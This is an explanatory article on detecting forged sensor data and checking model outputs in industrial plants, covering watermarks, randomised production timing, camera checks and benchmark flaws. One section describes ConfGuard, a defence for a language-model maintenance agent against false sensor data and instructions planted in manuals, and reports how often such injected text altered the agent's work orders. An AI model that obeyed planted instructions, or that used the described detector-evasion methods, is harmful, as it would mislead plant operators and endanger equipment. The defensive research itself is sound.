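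In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to lower the water's pH below 5, where it damages membranes and pipes. An early version of the detector had caught every simple attack the researchers tried. An attacker who adapted to the detector could still cause damage, in more than five minutes with the best process model and less than three with the other two. The extra minutes help only if something else can stop the acid pump in time.

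The researchers also used recorded traffic from a large US water utility. In that data, a model that combined two closely related signals limited undetected falsification more than a model of one signal did, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

Anand and colleagues treat finding the worst undetected harm as a general optimisation problem. In one of their examples, seven water tanks are connected but only the first has a detector. An attack on the water supply stays below the detector's threshold while the level in the sixth tank moves far from normal. In some models the worst undetected harm has no upper limit, so adjusting the threshold is pointless and engineers have to change the sensors or the controller. The calculation usually assumes the attacker knows everything about the plant, so it gives a worst case rather than a forecast.

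### Protected sensors and honest majorities

Protecting some of the meters blocks every attack of the form **a** = **Hc** if the protected meters alone are enough to determine all the unknowns. Any such attack would have to leave the protected readings unchanged, so it could not change the estimate. This requires at least as many protected meters as unknowns. One is enough for the pipe, while the grid with 1,122 meters would need about 300.

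Detection also depends on which meters are protected. Suppose pipe A splits into pipes B and C, with a meter on each. The flow in A must equal the sum of the flows in B and C, so any two flows determine the third. If only meter A is protected, an attacker can raise the reading for B by 5 and lower the reading for C by 5, and the readings will still be consistent. Protecting any two of the three meters prevents this.

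Calculating the fewest components an attacker must corrupt to stay hidden can help operators decide what to protect first. Anand and colleagues report that in a 14-bus grid, an attacker who had taken over one generator could hide the attack completely by corrupting two more components. For another generator, the attacker would have to corrupt six more.

Engineers who cannot guarantee that any particular sensor is safe can use redundancy. If three probes in the same oven read 199.8, 200.3 and 230 °C, the average is 210.0 °C, but the median is 200.3 °C. With one false probe out of three, the median never falls outside the range of the two genuine readings. If the false probe always reads higher than the others, the median is the larger of the two genuine readings, which is 0.28 °C too high on average.

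Taking the median of several sensors that measure the same temperature works only if fewer than half of them are false. Ignoring noise, suppose that at most *q* of *p* sensors are false and that two different temperatures could both explain the readings. At least *p* − 2*q* sensors would then have to agree with both temperatures. If *p* is greater than 2*q*, at least one sensor would have to report two values at once, which is impossible, so only one temperature can explain the readings. If exactly half the sensors are false and agree with each other, it is impossible to tell from the readings which half is genuine. If most are false, the attacker can control the median.

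| Probes on the oven | False probes, all reading the same | Can a comparison reveal a problem? | Does the median give the right temperature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 3 | No | No |
| 5 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The condition is stricter for sensors that measure different things. After any 2*q* of them are removed, the remaining sensors must still determine every unknown. The three meters on the branching pipe do not meet this condition even when only one meter is false. If A reads 105 while B and C add up to 100, at least one meter is wrong, but it could be any of the three.

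Redundant sensors also need separate paths to the software that compares them. If an attacker has a 5% chance of corrupting each of three probes independently, the chance of corrupting two or more is 0.7%. If all three send their readings through one PLC, and the attacker has a 5% chance of taking it over, the chance of corrupting two or more is at least 5%.

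## Can probing the plant or observing it independently expose a forged record?

A replayed recording of the oven can match genuine data in every statistic, but it cannot respond to anything that happens after the recording ends. An engineer can therefore make small random changes to the heater power and check whether the reported temperature follows them. The engineer can also compare the record with a separate instrument, such as a camera, that the attacker does not control.

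### A secret signal in the commands

Engineers call the random changes a watermark, after the hidden marks that identify electronic documents. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) credits Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli with first using the idea in control systems, in a 2009 paper on replay attacks. Each second, the controller adds a random number *e*ₖ to its normal heater command. The numbers average zero, and the attacker may know their distribution but not their values.

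The watermark must be secret. Without one, an attacker who controls the only sensor and knows the controller's rule can work out every command, simulate the oven with invented noise and report the simulated temperatures. No test on those readings could tell them from real ones. A secret watermark keeps the attacker from knowing the full command, and so from simulating the oven's response to it.

Mo and Sinopoli looked for the plant's missing response to the watermark with a chi-square test on Kalman filter residuals, which scatter more during a replay. They also showed that some plants do not need a watermark, because the gap between the filter's estimate and the recording grows until an ordinary test detects it.

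A simple way to test for the response is to calculate the correlation between the watermark and the next residual:

*ρ̂* = Σ*e*ₖ*r*ₖ₊₁ / √(Σ*e*ₖ² × Σ*r*ₖ₊₁²)

Here *r*ₖ₊₁ is the reading minus a prediction that uses every earlier command but leaves out the newest random number. Genuine readings contain the response to that number, so the correlation is positive. In a replay, the correlation is zero except for chance variation.

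Suppose the watermark typically moves the next reading by 0.05 °C, a tenth of the oven probe's noise. The correlation between the watermark and the next reading is then about 0.1. With *n* readings, the standard error is about 1/√*n*. After 900 readings, or 15 minutes, the standard error is about 1/30, so a correlation of 0.1 is about three standard errors from zero.

That is still too soon for a reliable alarm, because the correlation in genuine data also varies by chance. With a threshold halfway between the two values, at 0.05, the test would wrongly flag 6.7% of genuine 15-minute windows and miss 6.7% of replayed ones. With one-hour windows, both rates would fall to 0.13%, which would give about one false alarm a month.

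A stronger watermark shows sooner whether a record is forged, but it disturbs the oven more. The table assumes that the oven loses 1% of any extra heat each second and that the controller does not correct the disturbance.

| Typical effect on the next reading | Correlation | Time to reach three standard errors | Standard deviation added to the true temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 °C | 0.05 | 1 hour | 0.18 °C |
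| 0.05 °C | 0.1 | 15 minutes | 0.35 °C |
| 0.1 °C | 0.2 | 4 minutes | 0.71 °C |

The disturbance matters less in a process that already fluctuates. In Satchidanandan and Kumar's simplest model, where all the noise comes from the process and none from the sensor, a watermark with a correlation of 0.1 raises the variance of the temperature by only 1%. If the noise is not normally distributed, however, their method uses a watermark as large as the noise, which doubles the variance.

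### Who can defeat a watermark?

Satchidanandan and Kumar extended the method from replays to false readings of any kind. Their controller runs two tests on the variance of the residuals. After it subtracts the watermark's expected effect, only the variance of the process noise should remain. Without the subtraction, the variance should be larger by exactly the amount the watermark adds. They prove that if false readings from a stable linear plant pass both tests forever, the readings' mean squared error is zero, even if the attacker controls every sensor.

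The condition "forever" matters because the variance tests can take a long time to reveal a forgery. Suppose someone adds a constant 2 °C to the live readings inside the oven's control loop. Those readings still respond to the watermark, so the correlation stays at 0.1. If all the noise is in the process, the variance tests would need about 80 days to detect the offset at three standard errors. A CUSUM whose prediction does not use the suspect probe needs only seconds, so a plant with a watermark should keep its other tests.

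An attacker can also report true readings for months and then falsify them briefly. Satchidanandan and Kumar recommend testing short windows because a long average would dilute the attack's effect.

An attacker who learns the random numbers, for example by taking over the PLC that generates them, can forge the right response with a good model of the oven. The covert attack described in the previous section does not require the numbers. The attacker changes the heater command after the controller has added the watermark, then removes only the effect of that change from the live readings, so the response to the watermark remains. Satchidanandan and Kumar's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the heater receives the intended command.

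Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce watermarking's effect on control performance or to cover more kinds of plant. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that learns an unknown linear plant's behaviour while it runs and adjusts the watermark accordingly. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermark design to nonlinear plants, but only in simulation.

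*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to keep the watermark weak during normal operation and strengthen it when the readings look suspicious. In tests on a software emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller and on a physical stepper motor, it detected replays faster than the other watermarks tested and disturbed the machines less.

### Varying the timing of a production line

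A watermark on the oven changes the heat the parts receive. On an assembly line, an engineer can vary the timing instead. *Deception-Resistant Stochastic Manufacturing for Automated Production Lines* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach stochastic manufacturing, or StoM.

Production lines are easy to replay because they repeat themselves. When the researchers ran a robot through 600 identical welding cycles, the data from different cycles matched with an average *R*² of 0.99. They also found that several combinations of robot speed, conveyor speed and waiting time gave the same 30-second cycle. StoM chooses a new combination for every cycle:

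1. It picks a random duration for each step, within the machines' limits, while keeping the total the same.
2. It converts each duration into a speed or waiting time. The formula is *t* = *ω*₁/*c* + *ω*₂ + *ω*₃*c*, where *t* is the duration, *c* is the command and the three constants come from earlier cycles.
3. It works out from the reported data when each step began and ended.
4. It adds up the differences between the ordered and reported durations, ignoring their signs.

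Here is an invented cycle of 30 seconds.

| Step | Ordered | Genuine report | Replayed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part moves in | 6 s | 6.1 s | 8 s |
| Robot places part | 11 s | 10.9 s | 7 s |
| Welding | 5 s | 5.1 s | 9 s |
| Part moves out | 8 s | 7.9 s | 6 s |
| Sum of differences | | 0.4 s | 12 s |

A CUSUM then subtracts the normal average from each of these sums and accumulates the results over successive cycles. Three cycles with different commands are enough to fit the formula, and StoM needs no model of how the robots move. When two robots work together, StoM rejects any timing that would make them collide.

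Yang and colleagues tested StoM on two production lines they built. One imitates car manufacturing with two robots that simulate welding, and assemble and store parts. The other makes bottles at seven workstations with robots and machine tools. In more than 12,500 cycles covering ten operations, StoM detected over 99.1% of manipulated cycles, gave false alarms in fewer than 0.1% of normal ones and took less than 1.2 cycles to raise an alarm.

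These figures are averages, and some operations did worse. StoM caught at least 99.6% of the manipulated cycles in every operation when the replay was continuous. When the replay covered only five cycles in a hundred, the detection rate fell to 86% for turning and milling, and the average over the ten operations was 98.3%. The highest false-alarm rate was 0.6%, at one bottle workstation. That workstation's cycle takes 325 seconds, so this is about 1.6 false alarms a day. Even a rate of 0.1% would give almost three a day on a line with a 30-second cycle.

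The effect on efficiency was small. Cycle times differed from the target by an average of 2.7% on the car line and 1.8% on the bottle line. With fixed commands, the car line's cycle times had varied by about 0.6%, so StoM made the timing less regular. StoM also needs slack, because a line already running at full speed has no spare time to move between steps. The researchers argue that product quality does not suffer, since StoM leaves positions and time-critical processes such as cooling unchanged, but they did not measure it.

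Yang and colleagues assume an intruder who enters the network remotely, loads malicious code onto PLCs or robots and rewrites the data sent to the SCADA system, but cannot install equipment on the line. They accept that someone who knew both the random commands and the machines' behaviour could forge matching data. They suggest disguising the commands on the network, but the controller has to decode them, and the assumed intruder can already run code on the controller.

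The researchers also considered an intruder who records the line's response to every possible combination of commands. These recordings would take up 16 petabytes for welding and 108 petabytes for assembly, far more than the line's computers can store. But recordings of the car line's storing operation would take up only 3 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. An intruder who recorded each step separately and joined the recordings would probably need much less space.

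StoM checks only durations. If an attacker reported the true timing and falsified only the temperature of a weld, the sums would look normal.

### Power, sound and video

A separate instrument needs no secret signal, but its data must reach the detector by a path the attacker does not control. For example, an electricity meter could expose the covert attack on the oven, but it would miss the attack that raises one heater's power and lowers the other's, because total power hardly changes.

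A robot's power use and sound depend on how it moves. *ViSTR-GP* (Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work that compares these signals with the robot's reported movements. The signals are hard for attackers to fake, but measuring them requires extra sensors that are sensitive to noise, and fitting a power meter can mean working on the machine's wiring.

Their own method uses a camera above the robot. Software separates the arm from the background in each frame and estimates the angles of its six joints from the arm's outline. It then compares these estimates with the angles the robot reports. A statistical model trained on ten normal cycles describes how large the differences usually are at each point in the cycle, and a chi-square test flags unusual ones.

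A test of this method used a real robot arm that assembled a four-part model rocket. Normal joint angles were replayed while the arm moved 0.2, 0.5, 1 or 5 cm too low. The smallest error equals the manufacturing tolerance of the parts and is hard to see. For every error size, the method raised alarms sooner and more often than three simpler versions of it, and it flagged the 0.2 and 0.5 cm errors almost immediately.

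That speed is less impressive given how frequent the false alarms are. The researchers set the false-alarm rate at 0.5% of frames, or nine false alarms a minute at 30 frames a second. They note that they did not accumulate evidence over several frames, as a CUSUM would. Doing so could make false alarms much rarer.

It is also unclear what the test detected in the hardest trials. The camera's estimates had a typical error of 2.8°, whereas lowering an arm with a reach of 0.7 m by 2 mm changes a joint angle by only about 0.2°. The method can still detect such a small change if the camera's errors repeat in every cycle, because the model subtracts the usual error. But imperfect timing between the replayed angles and the live video could also have caused alarms. Replaying recorded angles while the robot moved normally would have distinguished between the two explanations, but every attack in the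 experiment changed the robot's movement.

Engineers must recalibrate the system if someone moves the camera, and the estimates get worse when something blocks its view. The method also assumes that nobody can tamper with the video. The experiment covered only one robot and one task.

In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) dropped that last assumption by adding a watermark to the robot's commands and checking the video for its effect. In their simulation, a robot arm reached for a target while avoiding a person's arm, and the attacker replaced the live video with a recording.

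The method detected 29 of 30 replays with the watermark on, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and none with it off. It also raised false alarms in 6 of 30 normal runs with the watermark on, compared with none with it off. In a separate test, the robot came within 3 cm of the person's arm in 20 of 30 attacked runs. When an alarm stopped the robot automatically, it never came that close. The attacker in these simulations could not observe the watermark.

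### Choosing between active and independent checks

The delays below come from different attacks and false-alarm rates, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Check | Main cost | Delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on the oven | Slightly unsteady temperature | 15 minutes to an hour | The random numbers are secret and the commands reach the heater unchanged |
| StoM | Spare time in the cycle, less regular timing | About one cycle | The attacker cannot forge data to match the random commands |
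| Camera (ViSTR-GP) | A camera, calibration and many false alarms | Almost immediate | The video is genuine |
| Watermark and camera | Small random movements, false alarms | About a second, in simulation | The attacker cannot observe the watermark |

For the oven, a second thermometer with its own cable and its own path to the detector is probably the better first purchase. It doesn't affect the product, it can reveal a constant offset, and it would show the covert attack's 10 °C gap in a single reading. A watermark can be installed as software, which makes it more attractive where a plant cannot fit another sensor or where hundreds of machines would each need one.

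## How can a model's output be tested before anyone acts on it?

The tests described so far examine readings, so none of them would have caught the change from 12 days to 120 in the factory press example. A model can also produce a bad estimate from readings that look normal. An estimate used to schedule repairs therefore needs its own test.

### Recomputing a random sample

The most direct test is to repeat the calculation on an independent system and compare the results. Repeating everything doubles the computing work, so a plant may prefer to check a random sample. If someone has falsified a share *f* of the results, the chance that *n* checks find at least one false result is

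1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the results are false, checking 59 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false result, whether the plant produces a thousand results or a million. The same chance requires 299 checks if 1% are false and 2,995 if 0.1% are false.

Sampling works poorly against an attacker who needs only one false result. If one of 1,000 estimates is false, checking 59 at random finds it 5.9% of the time. A plant should therefore recompute every result that could do serious harm if false, such as an estimate that lets a repair wait until after the next shutdown, and sample the rest.

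The formula also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the sample. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to ensure this for companies that rent AI models from a cloud provider. The provider sends the customer cryptographic fingerprints of its intermediate results before the customer chooses which parts to recompute. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could do the work properly only where it expected a check.

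A plant could do something similar by storing each estimate as it reaches the planner and sampling from the stored estimates later. The stored copy must be the one the planner received, because the vibration model's own log would still show 12 days if the estimate were changed on its way to the planner. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) proposes rechecking one random result from each successive group, which spreads the checks over time.

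Recomputing a result on a second system can expose corruption only if the second system is free of it. This is why fast16 spread to neighbouring computers, so that they would produce the same wrong results. If there is a 30% chance that both systems share the same corruption, no number of checks can raise the chance of detection above 70%. Recomputation also cannot reveal false readings, since both systems would calculate the same wrong answer from them.

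Even without tampering, results can differ slightly because computers round numbers differently, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Jin and colleagues found that with a common 16-bit number format, these rounding differences were often as large as the changes an attacker would need to make. A 32-bit format made the rounding differences at least 1,000 times smaller.

Language model outputs vary more. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs, even though every run was set to pick the most likely word at each step. The paper's method gives the same random numbers to the computer that produces the output and the one that checks it, and more than 98% of the words and word fragments then match. The paper sets the alarm threshold from the differences between honest runs.

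### Do several models agree?

A plant can also compare the outputs of different models. Suppose three inspection models each miss 10% of cracked lighters. If their errors are independent, a majority vote misses 2.8%. But if half of each model's errors come from cracks that none of the models can detect, perhaps because of poor lighting, the vote misses 5.8%.

The share of cracks that every model misses limits how accurate a vote among the models can be. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this limit for 67 language models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. Correlations between pairs of models had predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%. Engineers should therefore test their models on parts with known defects and count how often all of them fail together.

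Adding more models helps less than it seems. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the share of models that are right. It implies that *N* models whose errors have an average correlation *ρ* are worth about

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred models are worth fewer than two.

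Independently written programs can fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of a program and ran each on a million test inputs. Two or more versions failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if errors were independent. Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but with fully independent errors the average would have been less than one.

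Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same underlying models.

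A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best of them. In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three image classifiers, the best of which was 98.13% accurate. A simple majority vote was 97.88% accurate, partly because the weakest model decided whenever all three disagreed. Giving more weight to confident models and to those with fewer dangerous errors raised accuracy to 98.40%. On a production line, an inspector could examine the parts on which the models disagree.

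Deliberately falsified inputs are a harder test of voting among models. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a study of software that detects network intrusions, such inputs defeated a majority vote 60% of the time. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) tested models that replace slow simulations of nuclear reactor cooling. False inputs designed for one type of neural network fooled the other types in 2% to 36% of cases. Voting is therefore more useful when the models work in different ways, and more useful still when they also use different sensors.

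### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to add a range to its estimate of remaining life, because a single estimate doesn't show how wrong it might be.

Suppose an engineer has records of 99 machines that ran until they failed and were not used to train the model. The engineer takes one of the model's estimates for each machine, calculates how many days it was off, and sorts the errors by size. The 90th smallest error is 28 days. If a new machine resembles the others, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so there is a 90% chance it is no larger than 28 days. If the model's estimate for the new machine is 70 days, the 90% range is 42 to 98 days.

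With *n* past machines and an accepted miss rate *α*, the engineer uses the error with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The method requires the new machine to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of their errors is equally likely. It doesn't require normally distributed errors or a good model, though a poor model gives a wide range.

An attack breaks this condition because the attacker chooses the error. If a machine has 100 days left and false readings lower the estimate to 35, the range becomes 7 to 63 days. This range is as narrow as before and looks just as reliable, but it excludes the true value of 100 days.

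### A rule that remaining life cannot rise

ConfGuard, the system Arunkumar and colleagues built to protect a language-model maintenance agent, therefore doesn't rely on the 90% guarantee during an attack. The agent receives an estimate of the equipment's remaining life, looks up the repair procedure and issues a work order. An attacker can falsify the sensor data, insert text into the manuals the agent reads, or do both, but cannot alter ConfGuard or the data used to calibrate it.

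ConfGuard's *history check* compares each new estimate of a machine's remaining life with earlier ones, because remaining life cannot rise without a repair and falls by at most one cycle with each cycle of use. The check takes the last 30 estimates it accepted for the machine, subtracts from each the cycles that have passed since, and finds the median. Suppose estimates from 10, 5 and 1 cycles ago were 92, 84 and 81. Subtracting gives 82, 79 and 80, so the median is 80. With a tolerance of about 20 cycles, the check accepts a new estimate of 70 but refers an estimate of 45 to a person.

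A simpler check would accept any estimate from 0 to 125 cycles, the model's maximum output, with some tolerance for the conformal range. It would miss an attack that raised a failing engine's estimate from 10 to 90 cycles, because 90 is within the accepted range.

A fixed rule converts each conformal range into a decision. If the lower end is above 60 cycles, no action is necessary. As printed, the rule requires immediate maintenance only if the upper end is below 25 cycles. The upper end is 28 cycles above the estimate, so the estimate would have to be negative. The study's calculation of how quickly an attacker can cause a false alarm uses the lower end instead, so the printed rule is probably a mistake.

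The researchers tested the history check on 10,196 windows of C-MAPSS data, each 30 cycles long. They assumed an attacker who knew the thresholds and could shift an estimate by up to 65 cycles, then calculated how often this attacker could cause a harmful decision without triggering the check.

| Check | Genuine windows referred to a person | Healthy engines, needless maintenance possible | Failing engines, repair can be suppressed |
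|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | 0.4% | 52.9% | 15.1% |
| Engine's own history | 2.7% | 4.6% | 0% |

The comparison slightly favours the history check, because that check refers more genuine windows to people. On ten other engines, where the two checks had almost equal referral rates, the attacker could cause needless maintenance in 62.6% of healthy windows under the fixed range and 8.2% under the history check.

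Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a detector that measures how unusual the sensor data are, using the same kind of distance as Hotelling's *T*². It worked perfectly against a fixed pattern of errors, while the history check allowed false alarms in 0.6% of healthy windows. But the detector's threshold does not limit how far the estimate can move. When the attacker adjusted the errors to stay below that threshold, the attack succeeded in 50.4% of healthy windows, compared with 4.6% for the history check.

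The figures in the table are for an attack on a single window. A patient attacker can lower the estimate a little each time, and each false value the check accepts becomes part of the history for the next comparison. In the worst case the researchers calculated, such an attacker caused false alarms in 63.8% of healthy windows. Updating the history only at inspections, every 25 cycles, reduced this to 48.0%. With inspections every 50 cycles, the rate was 65.5% because the history was out of date.

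The patient attacker also suppressed maintenance on failing engines 22.1% of the time, the same rate as with no check. The main protection was that the model's estimates were hard to push upwards. False data could typically raise an estimate by only 9 cycles but lower it by 67. A different model might not have this advantage.

### Why calibration needs whole machine histories

Collecting thousands of genuine windows and setting the tolerance so that 5% of them exceed it does not reliably keep the false alarm rate at 5%. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate windows would. The check also leaves rejected estimates out of the history, so one false alarm can cause another in the next window. In a version that used only the last five estimates, a 5% target produced false alarms in 14.0% of windows.

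Arunkumar and colleagues instead calibrate on whole machine histories:

1. They run the check on each of *m* machines from the first window to the last, using genuine data.
2. They record the share of each machine's windows that the check refers to a person.
3. They add up the shares, add 1 and divide by *m* + 1.
4. They raise the threshold until the result is no more than 5%.

The added 1 represents the worst case for a new machine, in which the check refers every window. Even if the *m* machines cause no false alarms, the result is 1/(*m* + 1), so a 5% target requires at least 19 machines.

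This method reduced the false alarm rate of the five-estimate version from 14.0% to 3.4%. It made no difference to the 30-estimate version in the table, whose rate was already below the target. The guarantee covers only the average over machines. Even with 30 estimates, a tenth of the engines had false alarms in at least about 7.6% of their windows.

Many plants don't have 19 comparable histories. The study's only real data set, from an air compressor on the Porto metro, contained just two failures. Without the guarantee, and this time using ten estimates, the check referred 7.5% of genuine windows to people, and an attacker could still suppress maintenance in 18.3% of the windows near failure.

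### False instructions in a manual

The history check cannot stop an attack on the text the agent reads. Suppose a false service bulletin says to immediately replace an engine whose estimated remaining life is 70 cycles. The agent might report the estimate correctly and still order the replacement. ConfGuard's *decision check* compares the urgency of the work order with a fixed rule, which requires only an inspection at 70 cycles. It rejects the order, lets the agent try once more and refers a second failure to a person.

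Inserted text changed the urgency in 29% of cases with Qwen3-14B, a small open language model, when the only defence was a warning in the agent's instructions. With ConfGuard, it did so in none of 300 cases. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, because the check rejects every decision that departs from the rule. The test therefore shows only that the software works as intended.

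The check also corrected the agent's own mistakes. On genuine data, five small language models broke the rule in 41% to 65% of their first answers, mostly by choosing an inspection. One retry corrected all of these answers. The researchers did not test any leading commercial models, which might make fewer mistakes.

But if no other check stops a sensor attack, the decision check makes the attack worse, because it forces the agent to follow a rule based on a false estimate. The fixed pattern of sensor errors caused harmful decisions in 54% of cases without the decision check and in 88% with it. Adding the history check reduced the rate to 12%.

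ConfGuard also barely protects against text that leaves the urgency unchanged but alters the part number, the technician's qualifications or the date of the work. Such attacks succeeded in 16% of cases with ConfGuard and 18% without it. A separate check on where each value came from stopped them all, but 24% of these cases went to a person. The researchers accept ConfGuard's gap because a wrong part usually costs much less than a missed failure. A wrong date could be more serious if it delayed an urgent repair.

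### Forcing every decision onto people

An attacker who cannot change an agent's decisions may still be able to stop it from making them. False sensor data designed to trigger ConfGuard sent 96.1% of cases to people, compared with 8% in normal use. If a plant makes 100 maintenance decisions a day and each referral takes half an hour, as the researchers assume, the attack raises the staff's workload from 4 hours a day to 48.

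Other output tests share this weakness. An attacker who can mislead one of three voting models can make them disagree, and one who can alter the second computer's results can make a recomputation check fail.

A jump from 8 referrals a day to 96 is easy to notice, but even an increase to 16 would double the work. If referrals were independent, a CUSUM on the daily count would detect an increase to 16 in about three days. Detection would probably take longer in practice, because one machine often causes several referrals in a row.

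The backlog remains after the attack is detected. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest limiting the number of referrals per machine but have not tested this. A limit also requires a default decision for cases over the limit. By flooding the system, an attacker could suppress repairs if the default is to do nothing, or cause needless work if it is to carry out maintenance. Servicing machines at fixed intervals would be a safer fallback, because the schedule doesn't depend on the readings. Staff should also deal first with the machines whose failure would do the most harm, so that a flood of false referrals cannot hide a dangerous fault.

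## How well do the detectors work in real plants?

Recordings of attacks on working plants are scarce, so researchers test detectors mainly on data from small test plants and simulations. The results are often much better than operators should expect in a working plant.

### The benchmarks and their defects

The best-known benchmark is SWaT, a water-treatment test plant in Singapore. In its most studied recording, from 2015, the plant ran normally for seven days, and researchers then attacked it 36 times over four days. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* lists some of the attacks' aims, including making tanks overflow or run dry, breaking pipes and stopping filtration. The data from those four days contain 449,919 rows, 12.14% of which fall within an attack, according to *DKD-KAN* (2026), a study of a lightweight intrusion detector.

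In *TimeSeAD*, Wagner, Michels and colleagues (2023) found serious defects in the data behind many published results. One attack in the SWaT dataset lasts nearly ten hours and makes up two-thirds of the attack data. A detector that caught only this attack and raised no false alarms would have an F1 score of about 79%, despite missing the other 35 attacks.

The plant's normal readings also change sharply in the second half of the attack recording, and some attacks seem to have had lasting effects. If a detector flags these effects after the labelled attack has ended, those alarms count as false. Wagner and colleagues found similar problems in WADI, a test plant for water distribution, and concluded that neither data set is suitable for evaluating detectors.

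Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, likewise recommend that researchers stop using SWaT as a benchmark. They also found that researchers use different subsets of WADI's 127 sensors, often without listing the ones they chose. Attacks make up 9.45% of the data in one version of WADI they tested and 5.31% in the other, so WADI scores from different papers may not be comparable.

Simulations avoid some of these problems but are further from a real plant. BATADAL, for example, simulates a town's water network with 43 variables and includes a year of normal operation and 14 attacks.

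### How scoring rules inflate results

Many papers use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) justifies the rule on the grounds that a single alert may be enough for staff to react in time. In the paper's small worked example, the rule raises the F1 score from 32% to 85%.

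One alert may be enough, but the rule credits a detector with every second of an attack it flags even once, while counting false alarms second by second. Suppose a detector flags 1% of seconds at random. It has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one second of a ten-minute attack. If every attack lasted ten minutes and attacks made up 12.14% of the data, as they do in SWaT, its F1 score would be 96% with the rule and 2% without it. In a plant, it would raise 864 false alarms a day.

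*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores could match the best published methods in this way. Sarfraz and colleagues later compared random guessing with several neural networks and with principal component analysis (PCA). The table gives some of their F1 scores on SWaT.

| Method | With point adjustment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 96.3% | 21.8% |
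| Anomaly Transformer (neural network) | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| GDN (neural network) | 86.6% | 81.0% |
| TranAD (neural network) | 86.5% | 79.9% |
| PCA | 89.5% | 83.3% |

Random guessing scores higher than every other method when the rule is applied. PCA scores highest without the rule, although it is much simpler than the networks. The researchers also trained simple linear models to imitate GDN and TranAD, and these scored almost the same as the originals. The networks' complexity therefore seems to have improved their scores little on this data.

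Even the scores in the right-hand column are optimistic. Sarfraz and colleagues followed the usual practice of choosing the threshold that gave the best F1 score on the test data, but an engineer has to choose the threshold before an attack happens.

Point adjustment is still in use. *DARTs* (2025), which proposes a detector for plants with many sensors, applies it to all its reported results, including those on SWaT and WADI.

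Some of the replacement scores have weaknesses too. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested them with random detectors on six datasets, which did not include SWaT. One replacement, the affiliation score, gives credit for alarms close in time to an attack. On this measure, a single random run came within 10% of the best real detector's score on 11% of the data series, and the best of 41 random runs did so on 98%. Scores based on the precision–recall curve, which shows precision at every level of recall, were much harder to inflate.

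The same difference appears on SWaT in *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025). Random guessing scored higher than PCA on the affiliation score (69% against 62%) but much lower on a score based on precision and recall (20% against 77%). *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that the ranking of detectors can also depend on how researchers tune them and split the data. A lead of a few points, such as the one in the study by Sokolov and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that a detector is better.

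Plant engineers would learn more from separate figures for the share of attacks detected, the delay before the first alarm and the number of false alarms a day.

### Attacks the detector has never seen

Some detectors learn from examples of attacks as well as normal data, and their developers have reported detection rates above 99%. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) tested such detectors on types of attack that were missing from their training data. For some types, the detection rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. These detectors may be useful against known attacks, but the reported rates above 99% do not apply to new ones.

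Detectors trained only on normal data avoid this problem. In *ProvICS*, Shibbir and Tosh (2026) built a test system in which a real controller ran a simulated chemical reactor. They recorded 48 hours of normal operation and then 22 hours that included 32 attack events. They trained their detectors only on normal data, so none of the attacks appeared in training.

| Data used | Attacks detected, out of 32 |
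|---|---|
| Process readings and commands | 17 |
| Modbus messages | 22 |
| Computer logs | 24 |
| All three combined | 32 |

The logs recorded which programs ran and which files and network connections they used. Some attacks hardly disturbed the reactor but left traces in the logs, which explains much of the benefit of combining the data.

Shibbir and Tosh counted an attack as detected if the detector flagged at least one of the 60-second windows it overlapped. This rule is as lenient as point adjustment, but it probably made little difference here. The amount of data recorded suggests that the attacks lasted about three minutes on average, so a false alarm would coincide with one by chance only about 5% of the time.

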